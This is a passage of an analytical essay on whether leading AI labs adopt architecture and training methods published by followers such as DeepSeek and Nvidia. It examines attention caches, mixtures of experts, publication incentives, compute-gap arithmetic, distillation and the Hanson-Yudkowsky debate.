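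OpenAI didn't use MLA in its gpt-oss models, although MLA was available to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024 as the end of the models' training data, a month after DeepSeek published MLA. The models instead use grouped-query attention in eight groups. In every other layer, attention reaches back only 128 tokens, so the model stores no more than that for those layers. OpenAI says this follows its own GPT-3 model from 2020.

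This design saves about as much memory as MLA. Each head has 64 entries, so a layer stores

$$2 \times 8 \times 64 = 1{,}024$$

numbers per token. In the layers with short windows, the total stops growing after 128 tokens. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the average over both types of layer is about 519 numbers per token, compared with 576 for V3. OpenAI's saving is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden state in gpt-oss has 2,880 entries and V3's has 7,168, so a smaller cache is to be expected. The short windows also restrict what half the layers can read. Still, OpenAI had a way to control the cache that it had developed itself and knew well, and had less to gain from MLA than a lab without one.

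OpenAI cites Google researchers for the mixture of experts and cites no paper by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later took up one method from gpt-oss, including an extra number in each attention head's softmax, and used it in V4.

Google has more ways of its own to shrink the cache. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in which, except in the smallest, five layers with a limited window alternate with one that reads the whole text. In the full layers of the larger models, Google also reuses each key as the value, so that the model needn't store both. There is a complication, because position encoding rotates the keys but not the values. Google rotates only a quarter of each key's entries, so the other three-quarters are the same in the key and the value and can share storage. The full layers therefore store

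$$\frac{1 + 0.25}{2} = 62.5\%$$

of the usual cache, which fits the saving of 37.5% that Google reports. For a text of 32,000 tokens, with the cache in 8-bit numbers, Gemma 4 31B needs about 1.1 gigabytes. V3's cache would take up about the same at that precision, though V3 is a much larger model and so gets more out of each gigabyte.

Gemma's experts look more like DeepSeek's. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B has 128 routed experts, of which it uses eight per token, and one shared expert that is always active. DeepSeek's V3 uses the same numbers per token. No other disclosed design from a leader comes so close to a follower's. But Google researchers did much of the early work on mixtures of experts, and eight is a round number, so Google may well have arrived at the same pattern independently. In their report,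 Gemma's developers credit a 1991 paper for the mixture of experts. DeepSeek's models appear in a ranking of competitors, as they do in Meta's announcement.

These open models may also differ from what OpenAI and Google sell. OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b small enough to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Google designed Gemma 4 for hardware users already own, including phones. A leader's largest closed models run on thousands of linked chips and may need a different design. A lab that wants to keep a method private also has reason to leave it out of an open release. OpenAI says the techniques it used to train gpt-oss to reason are similar to those behind its closed model o3, but it doesn't describe them. So the open models show that OpenAI and Google could do without MLA, but they don't show that the companies' best models do. Anthropic doesn't release open models, so outsiders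 can't make even this comparison.

### The best-documented case is Nvidia

Nvidia, a large US company though not a leader in the sense used here, credits DeepSeek in its published research. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model and cites DeepSeek's papers for the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction produces extra tokens that developers can use as a draft, which the full model checks in one step.

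This case comes close to meeting all three conditions for proof. The earlier model in the Nemotron 3 family didn't have multi-token prediction, and DeepSeek had already published its use of the method in a very large model. Nvidia then added it to Nemotron 3 Super and named DeepSeek as a source. But Nvidia also cites Meta's original paper on the method, so it isn't clear how much came from DeepSeek.

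Nvidia then changed the method. In the usual version, each extra prediction has its own layer, so a model can draft only as many tokens as it has such layers. Reusing one layer allows longer drafts, but that layer was trained only on correct text, while in use it has to build on its own predictions. Nvidia trained two prediction layers with shared parameters, so that the shared layer learned to predict at different distances. With drafts of seven tokens, Nemotron 3 Super averaged 3.45 accepted tokens per step, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. These are Nvidia's own measurements, though it also reports that a rival Qwen model did better than Nemotron on code and maths.

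Nvidia made a bigger change to the experts. Its engineers worked out that the traffic between chips grows in proportion to *d* × *K*, where *d* is the length of the vector sent to each expert and *K* the number of experts per token. They compress each token's vector before sending it, let the experts work on the short version, and expand the combined result afterwards:

$$N' = N\,\frac{d}{\ell}, \qquad K' = K\,\frac{d}{\ell}$$

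Here ℓ is the compressed length, *N* is the total number of experts in an ordinary design, and *K* is the number that design uses per token. Nemotron 3 Super shrinks the vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so it can have four times as many experts, and use four times as many per token, for similar traffic. This lets it have 512 experts and use 22 per token. MLA shrinks the cache by the same kind of compression, but Nvidia's engineers present their version as the result of their own analysis of how chips handle experts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a later Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters that uses the same design.

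Nvidia didn't adopt all of DeepSeek's methods. It cited DeepSeek and knew its work in detail, but had no need for MLA, DeepSeek's best-known method, in Nemotron 3 Super. Most of the model's layers use Mamba, which keeps a memory of fixed size instead of a growing cache, much like the linear attention in Kimi K3. The few attention layers use grouped-query attention with only two groups and store 512 numbers per token, fewer than DeepSeek's V3 stores with MLA.

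Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it has less to lose by naming its sources than OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models. Its fuller disclosure therefore doesn't show that it borrowed more.

### The evidence for each method

The table brings together the methods covered so far. The last column concerns only the leaders, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Method | Who had it first | Known users | Evidence that a leader took it from a follower |
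|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot, Zhipu, Mistral | None; gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use other methods |
| FP8 training | Researchers from 2018; Nvidia and others with recipes in 2022 | DeepSeek, Meta, Nvidia | None; leaders may have used it before DeepSeek |
| Many small experts with a shared one | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Moonshot, Nvidia, Google (Gemma 4) | Weak: Gemma 4's numbers resemble V3's |
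| Multi-token prediction | Meta researchers, 2024 | DeepSeek, Nvidia | Weak: Google has a similar feature but credits another paper |
| Reinforcement learning for long reasoning | OpenAI, by September 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others | None for the main idea, which OpenAI had first |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu | None; Jordan now works at OpenAI |

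Google's feature in the fourth row is a small extra network that drafts tokens for Gemma 4. It reads the main model's KV cache, so it doesn't need to process the prompt itself. Google credits EAGLE, a 2024 method for drafting text faster. DeepSeek also used multi-token prediction to improve its main model, but Google doesn't report using the drafter that way.

The evidence of adoption is strong for followers and for Nvidia, and weak or absent for all three leaders, partly because followers publish. If OpenAI had put MLA into its main models in late 2024, the table's last column would look the same. The table is better evidence against the forecast that Western labs would copy DeepSeek "almost immediately". OpenAI released gpt-oss six months after that forecast, and Google published its Gemma 4 report almost a year and a half after it. Neither model used the one method that Patel and colleagues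 said had caught the leaders' attention.

### What slows adoption or makes it unnecessary

Even a leader that wanted to use a method immediately would often have to wait for its next model, because it has to choose its form of attention and number of experts before training starts. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which would be between January and April 2024. DeepSeek published MLA that May. When DeepSeek released V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the strongest models on sale, but it was too old to contain MLA unless Anthropic had invented it separately. Examining it for signs of borrowing would therefore not have shown whether Anthropic planned to use MLA in its next model.

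A lab's chips also affect which published methods it can use. Google trained Gemma 4 on its own processors, called TPUs, so DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's inaccurate sums is no use there unless TPUs have the same fault. Meta, which trains on Nvidia chips, and OpenAI, which trained gpt-oss on Nvidia's H100s, could use much more of what DeepSeek published with less work.

A leader may also already have a method that works as well. OpenAI's alternating windows and Google's shared keys both address the problem that MLA solves. Google's developers credit Shazeer's 2019 paper for part of their approach, so they were extending Google's own earlier work. For a lab in that position, MLA's gain over its existing design may be too small to justify months of testing. Skipping MLA may also have done little harm in the long run, since DeepSeek itself dropped it in V4.

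## Why followers publish, and when they stop

Leaders can learn from followers' research only while followers keep publishing it. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have to explain how they build their models, and a company that spends months on a method has obvious reasons to keep it secret.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its research. Asked whether rivals would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had published two months earlier, Liang replied that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, and said that open source and published papers "do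 not cost us anything".

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thought that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and that a company that shares its work earns respect and attracts staff. This matters to DeepSeek because it recruits mostly new graduates and doctoral students. The V2 paper brought the company attention abroad. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, praised it and used its training set-up for his own models.

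Liang's claim that publishing is free is an exaggeration. He told the same interviewer that "there are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost", and a good paper reduces both. A team spent months getting multi-head latent attention to work, and a rival with the paper could largely skip that work. But DeepSeek had less to lose than a leader would, because the labs Liang most wanted to catch were already ahead. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computation as the best foreign ones for the same result, twofold because of their model designs and training and twofold because of their data. He also didn't need to earn much from the models, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything.

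### Selling a model that anyone can download

High-Flyer is no longer DeepSeek's only source of funding. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time and considering a stock-market listing in Shanghai. In July a transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), so it is a less certain record of his remarks than the 2024 interview.

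According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open, and that this didn't conflict with charging customers. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (Liu, 2026) gives Liang's reasoning. Running a large model is hard, running it cheaply is harder, and few companies are willing and able to assign the staff needed to match DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a new batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months.

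ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek's licence lets companies run its models on their own machines for free, so DeepSeek earns its revenue from customers who pay it to run the models for them. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that R1 brought in an average of $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545% of its costs, which implies costs of about $87,000 a day. Developers of open models can also charge for further training or for help with running the models, according to an interview in AI Proem.

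This business depends on DeepSeek being better than others at running its own models. The company gave away some of that advantage when it released DeepInfer.

DeepSeek publishes formulas and settings but keeps its data private, which a rival could use immediately, without the testing that formulas and settings require. In the excerpts published in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and that carefully labelled data accounts for most of the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic in the last stages of training.

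### Ironmakers who shared their furnace designs

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares AI labs with the 19th-century ironmakers of Cleveland, in north-east England, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces. These firms built taller furnaces and blew in hotter air to save fuel. Because theory was of little help, each firm learned from how its neighbours' furnaces performed. The economist Robert Allen used these ironmakers as his example in 1983 when he coined the term "collective invention".

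Allen suggested several reasons why a firm would give such results away. Secrets were hard to keep, engineers wanted to make a name for themselves, and some firms owned local ore deposits that became more valuable as the whole district's costs fell. The first two are close to what Liang says about DeepSeek. The third applies only to a company that owns something that gains value when everybody's methods improve. Alibaba has a cloud business that rents out computers for running models, and Meta has its apps. DeepSeek has far fewer such assets, although Liang told investors he would like to see thousands of companies build on its models.

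The comparison has limits. Habibi points out that the firms in these historical cases were often small and couldn't afford much research, whereas large technology companies are central to AI. The ironmakers also learned from one another, while OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's reports without publishing anything in return.

In 2003 Dietmar Harhoff, Joachim Henkel and Eric von Hippel examined why firms reveal innovations without being paid. They gave four main conditions that favour it:

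- other people improve the innovation and the firm benefits;
- the firm's design becomes a standard;
- the firm competes little with those who learn from it;
- the firm gains a good reputation or gets information in return.

The first condition fits the followers well. DeepSeek's V4 drew on Moonshot's work with Muon, and Moonshot's K3 applies Muon to each attention head separately, as Zhipu had done. DeepSeek's designs have also become something of a standard. Nvidia, AMD and the developers of vLLM and SGLang worked to make V4 run faster, which helps anyone who uses the model.

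The third condition is the doubtful one. In the 2024 interview, the journalists say DeepSeek's low prices started a price war among Chinese companies. In the leaked transcript, Liang expects only three or four of those companies to end up in serious competition. Any Chinese lab that learns from DeepSeek's papers may take customers from DeepSeek.

Competing with the leaders can be a reason for followers to publish. In *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated notes from a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors held days after the release of R1. One conclusion from the meeting was that "open source controls the margins of the whole market". If an open model can do 95% of what a closed one does, customers won't pay much more for the closed one. A follower that gives its model away loses some sales, but a leader may have to cut prices across a much larger business.

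### Why a larger lead favours secrecy

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, treats the choice to open a model as a trade-off between growth and immediate income. Outsiders improve an open model and find new uses for it, while keeping the model closed lets the company sell access.

The value of outside help depends on the company's size. A small company has few products to improve with it. A company that owned nearly all the products that use AI would do most of the work itself, so outsiders would add little. Companies in between gain the most. A simplified version of the idea, much cruder than Habibi's own model, is that a company should open its model if

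$$s\,(1-s)\,B > R$$

where *s* is the company's share of all products that could use the model, *B* is the most that outside improvements could be worth across those products, and *R* is the income from access that the company gives up. The factor 1 − *s* represents the work that the company doesn't do itself.

If *B* is $10 billion and *R* is $1 billion, a company with 2% of the products would gain about $0.2 billion from openness and one with 95% about $0.5 billion, so both should stay closed. A company with 30% would gain $2.1 billion, so it should open its model. But if its model pulled far enough ahead of the free alternatives that selling access would bring in $3 billion, it should keep the model closed.

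Habibi's data are consistent with this. When a new model scored 10 points higher on a 100-point benchmark than the best open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other businesses, all else being equal. Openness also had the predicted benefit, as researchers became noticeably more active after Meta released LLaMA. These figures are correlations, so they can't show that a lead causes a company to close its models. They also predate R1 and include little from the Chinese labs that now dominate open releases.

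Habibi measures a model's lead over the best open model. A company that trails OpenAI by months can therefore still have a strong reason to close its model if no open model is nearly as good. Moonshot was in roughly this position in July 2026, when its K3 trailed the best American models but was the strongest open one. Moonshot released K3 under a stricter licence than K2's.

### Companies that changed course

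Meta's reasons for openness fit Habibi's account. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg talked about building generative AI into every Meta product and expected little near-term revenue from Llama. In a July 2024 essay on open source, he argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's income because Meta, unlike the closed labs, didn't rely on selling access to models. He added that competition was so strong that giving away one model wouldn't give away a large advantage.

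By 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had become more cautious about open-sourcing Meta's models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By December Meta was reportedly considering a closed successor to Llama. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, and in August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta now seems to decide whether to release weights model by model.

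Alibaba has long released the weights of many Qwen models while keeping some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max, for paying customers. Baidu switched from closed to open models in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. Its closed models had not made it a leader, so it had little to protect.

A follower closing its weights matters less to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than ending its technical reports would, because the three leaders already have stronger models. A company could sell its best model and still publish its methods, and Liang's argument about recruitment would apply equally to publishing papers without weights.

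Governments could also interrupt the flow of research. Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution described a big debate in Washington in July 2026 about open models, which he said Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate. The US government had considered adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist but held off to avoid angering Beijing, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit, likely to keep top models open-source*. A blacklisting would target a company's supplies and wouldn't stop American researchers from reading its papers.

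### The leaders give less back

Google published the Transformer and much of the early work on mixtures of experts, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its approval process for papers and was holding back some on generative AI for six months. In that time, many methods lose most of their value to a rival. OpenAI had already stopped describing how it built its main models, starting with GPT-4. Google has also kept its flagship models closed while releasing smaller ones, as Habibi notes, so outsiders see its less valuable designs.

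The followers still learn from the leaders. DeepSeek took one of V4's attention methods partly from an OpenAI publication, and every lab learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the effort. But the leaders seldom disclose the settings and failed experiments that make the followers' reports useful.

Habibi's theory also predicts that a company with a large lead may want to slow open development, and he links this to some technology companies' calls to regulate open releases of advanced models. Those companies cite safety as their reason, and they could have both motives.

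Any follower that overtakes the leaders would face the same incentives. Secrecy might protect a method only temporarily, as Liang says, but even a short head start is worth far more to a company that can charge the highest prices in the market. Such a company could also recruit more easily, whether or not it published. When the interviewer in 2024 reminded Liang that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had started out open and later closed their models, he answered, "We will not change to closed source." At the 2026 investor meeting, if the transcript is genuine, he said only that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open. Later that year, DeepSeek set safety conditions for releasing them.

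## Does shared knowledge remove a leader's advantage?

When a follower publishes a method, the leaders can use it as well as other followers. Whether this brings the labs closer together depends on who already had the method and who has the most chips to run it on. A small formula helps to separate these effects. A lab's effective compute is

$$E = C \times S \times P$$

where *C* is the computing power the lab can put into a model, *S* is the compute multiplier from shared methods, which every lab knows, and *P* is the multiplier from private methods, which only that lab has. The formula assumes that the methods save on different things, so their gains multiply in full. Dividing the leader's effective compute by the follower's gives the gap between them:

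$$\frac{E_L}{E_F} = \frac{C_L}{C_F} \times \frac{P_L}{P_F}$$

*S* cancels out. Shared methods make both labs' models better but don't change the gap, as long as both labs use them.

### What happens when a follower discovers something

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power. That ratio is realistic for some followers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The ratio was probably too high for DeepSeek in early 2025, when Amodei guessed that the major US labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, though he expected the gap to grow greatly.

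Suppose the leader also has private methods that double its effective compute, roughly as in the opening section's example of a lab that keeps its methods secret for six months. The follower has none, so if its effective compute is 1, the leader's is 20.

Suppose a leader has 20 times as much compute as a follower, and the follower discovers a method that triples effective compute. If the follower keeps the method private, the gap shrinks to about 6.7x. If it publishes the method and the leader adopts it, the gap is 20x again, though both can train much better models than before.

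If the follower instead independently finds the leader's own secret 2x method, publishing it doesn't help the leader, who already uses it. The gap falls to 10x, and every other lab that adopts the method gains on the leader too. DeepSeek's R1 paper had roughly this effect on OpenAI's lead in reasoning models.

In practice, publishing a method often doesn't help both labs equally. A published 3x method might do the same job as the leader's private 2x method, much as multi-head latent attention does the same job as OpenAI's short attention windows. The leader would then use the better method and reach 30 while the follower reached 3, a 10x gap. Some methods also suit only the follower's hardware. DeepSeek's methods for coping with the slow links between its H800 chips could narrow the gap even after publication, because a lab with faster links has little use for them.

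### From multiples to months

A follower whose effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year needs

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln g}$$

months to reach the leader's present level. (The leader will have moved on by then.) Amodei's guess for progress in methods is about 4x a year. Training runs also keep getting bigger. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computation in the largest runs had doubled every six months since 2010, which is another 4x a year. Together that makes 16x, but this is probably too high because Amodei's guess seems to include some of the gains from better chips. The table uses both rates.

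| What the follower does | Leader | Follower | Gap | Months behind at 4x a year | Months behind at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 | 1 | 20x | 26 | 13 |
| Finds a 3x method and keeps it private | 20 | 3 | 6.7x | 16 | 8 |
| Publishes the 3x method, and the leader adopts it | 60 | 3 | 20x | 26 | 13 |
| Finds the leader's 2x method and publishes it | 20 | 2 | 10x | 20 | 10 |

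The leader's private 2x is worth six months at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Its chips are worth much more.

If DeepSeek is right that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, the gap in computing power is only 2x to 4x, even at the faster rate. In that case, DeepSeek either had much more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power for its main model or had help from something the formula leaves out. The first is possible because leaders don't use all their chips for one model. Epoch AI says AI labs use most of their compute for experiments.

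A follower benefits for a while because the leader takes time to adopt its method. The follower usually publishes the method alongside a finished model, so the leader starts late. If the leader needs three months to test the 3x method and three more to train a model with it, the gap stays at 6.7x for six months before returning to 20x. A follower that published a new 3x method every year would face a 6.7x gap half the time.

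Delays also hurt followers when they copy leaders. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's method would need a new training run of perhaps three months to use it. At a growth rate of 16x a year, the leader's effective compute doubles in that time.

### Why the lab with the most chips tends to stay ahead

Epoch AI considers whether a lab with little compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. It argues that each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay just as far behind if both benefited equally.

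Past discoveries give little reason to expect smaller labs to invent faster than the leaders. Epoch AI notes that the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from labs with plenty of compute, though this doesn't prove that chips caused the discoveries. Experiments take chips, and some methods, such as the Transformer, save more in larger training runs, so they help the biggest labs most. The leaders can also pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Smaller labs may still have some reasons to invent more. They need efficiency more urgently, and they can test risky ideas in smaller training runs. Leaders waste more when a large run fails, so they may prefer recipes they trust.

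Copying can work with very little information, and knowing that something is possible seems to be a large part of what a copier needs. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computation.

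However, leaders can copy too, and they can read an open lab's papers much more easily than that lab can learn the leaders' methods. Researchers also move between labs in both directions. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying gave them most of what they needed.

Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the cost of training. They say that a gain in efficiency, whether from better chips or better methods, has two effects:

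- The access effect means that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more labs can reach it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect means that a lab that spends as much as before gets a better model.

The same improvement that helps a smaller lab reach the old frontier also helps the largest spenders move past it, so they are usually ahead by the time the smaller lab gets there. This fits Amodei's observation that companies put the savings from such improvements into larger models.

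A follower's publication could even help a leader reach a new capability first. Suppose a model can do an important new task only when its developer has an effective compute of 50. Neither lab in the example can build such a model at the start. After the follower publishes its 3x method, the leader has 60 and can build one, while the follower has 3. At a growth rate of 16x a year, the follower would need another 12 months to get there. For that year, the leader would be the only one of the two selling the capability.

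Shared methods also don't stop the gap in chips from growing. Epoch AI expects leading US companies to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls and China's weaker chip industry hold Chinese labs back. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer term.

### When a large gap matters less

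A tenfold gap in computing power doesn't make a model ten times as useful. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a lab with a thousand times the computing power gains almost nothing on that task. Once the leader is near the ceiling, further shared improvements mostly help other labs catch up.

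Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when a leader's measured advantage disappears. They assume that both labs benefit from better chips and methods but only the leader also increases its spending every year, so the gap in effective compute widens forever. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, the difference between the two labs still shrinks toward zero. On a measure without a limit, the difference usually persists or grows. It disappears only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute *C*, more slowly than log log *C*.

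The choice of measure can therefore decide the answer. Under a well-known scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues say, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve a model's errors on a test. The follower's error rate compared with the leader's is then roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon_F}{\varepsilon_L} \approx \left(\frac{E_L}{E_F}\right)^{0.15}$$

With a 20x gap, the follower's model makes about 1.6 times as many errors as the leader's. When the leader's model fails 5% of the questions, the follower's fails 8%, a difference of three percentage points. When those rates later fall to 0.5% and 0.8%, the difference is only 0.3 points. A customer comparing test scores would then say the follower had caught up, but one who loses money on each mistake would still lose about 1.6 times as much with the follower's model.

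Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the best possible score is 100%. The other wants the system to work alone on the longest task it can manage. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while the second will always benefit from more compute.

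*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. According to Kanitkar, Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models, but the best US models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks.

Pilz and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where a small lead is worth a great deal because the customer has an opponent. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs to beat the other side's argument. A leader may also keep customers after losing its technical lead if it has built its models into products that people find hard to leave.

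### Distillation favours the lab that is behind

Shared methods cancel out, but distillation doesn't, because a leader has no stronger model whose outputs it could train on. In the formula, it gives the follower an extra factor, *D*:

$$E_F = C_F \times S \times P_F \times D$$

If the follower's gain from distillation, *D*, is 3, the gap falls from 20x to 6.7x, as it would with a private 3x method. The leader can't cancel this gain by using distillation too, but it can restrict access to its models. *D* also shrinks as the follower's model approaches the leader's, because there is less left to learn. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

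The size of the gain from distillation is uncertain. Epoch AI studied the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Matching their results without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute on the science test GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on a maths test. Savings that vary this much between tests are a poor measure of the gain in general ability. Olmo 3 is a broader example. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

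Small models also retain less of what they learn. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while the distilled Qwen models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8% respectively. A follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well in many kinds of task. Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. That would explain much of the difference between the 20x in the example and the 2x to 4x that DeepSeek's estimate for V4 implies.

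In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models on a large scale. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk since 2024 to do this, and that it had let DeepSeek understate the training cost of V3, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". DeepSeek had always said its figure covered only the official training run, so the dispute is partly about whether that run depended on the leaders' spending.

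Osmonbekov also quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, who says that having fewer chips led Chinese labs to find forms of attention that need much less compute. Both explanations can be true. But if distillation explains much of how close the followers' models have come to the leaders', their published methods explain less of it, and a leader that adopts those methods should expect a smaller gain than the followers' results suggest.

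### Would AI projects share their advances?

The formula describes gradual competition, but people have also argued about whether one project could suddenly leave all the others behind. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI system able to improve itself would probably make a fast, local jump in ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes his definition of "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

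Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that builds tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought history counted against such a plan. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to help his team build better computer tools. The team invented the mouse and demonstrated early forms of hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

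He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Information leaks and shared standards keep competitors close, because the others can copy the best one. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He focused mostly on that factor and on the advantage from earlier wins.

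Yudkowsky argued that improvements would mostly stay inside the project that made them, because AI programs differed too much for one to use what another had learned. Two programs that had each learned about apples would store the knowledge in incompatible forms, and a change to one program's code would be useless to a program with a different design. He also said that few algorithms had spread widely through the field. Finally, he argued that a sudden jump would already have begun by the time AI systems understood their own workings well enough to trade improvements.

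Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. Researchers pursuing their own visions tend to ignore compatibility, while commercial developers work hard at it. He thought people who started from scratch rarely beat established groups that shared their improvements. In a later passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson adds that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had mattered only modestly to its performance.

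On this point, Hanson's forecast has held up better so far. Nearly all large language models now use the Transformer, and methods such as Muon have spread between labs within months. Yudkowsky was right that one model's parameters are generally useless inside a model of a different design, but distillation avoids this problem by training the second model on text generated by the first. He had also expected that importing another program's knowledge would be harder for a new program than learning from standard examples, which is close to how distillation works.

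Hanson's claim about overall design looks weaker. Switching to long reasoning brought a much larger gain than most changes do, and Amodei says labs occasionally find a method worth 10x.

Secrecy is now the main barrier to using another lab's improvements, but neither side's case relied mainly on it. Yudkowsky expected technical differences to keep improvements local, whereas a leader today could use most of another lab's methods if it knew them. UberTool resembles a modern leader in keeping its best tools to itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats secrecy as the deciding condition. A single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone can then assemble a state-of-the-art system when doing so is worthwhile. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leading one could have a substantial advantage over its nearest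 rival.

The evidence from 2024 to 2026 also concerns methods that people found, with growing help from AI. It doesn't show what would happen if AI systems did most of the research, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Unpublished breakthroughs

Shared methods don't limit how large a private discovery can be. If two leaders have equal chips and one finds a 10x method, it gains the equivalent of 10 to 20 months of progress at the rates used above. How long it keeps that lead depends on how quickly its rivals find the method too.

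Followers who publish can shorten that time a great deal. Suppose that five rivals are looking for the method and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any month. (These numbers are invented.) A single rival would need 20 months on average. But on average one of the five finds it after

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.95^5} \approx 4.4$$

months. If that rival publishes, all the others learn it then. If nobody publishes, each of them still has to wait 20 months on average.

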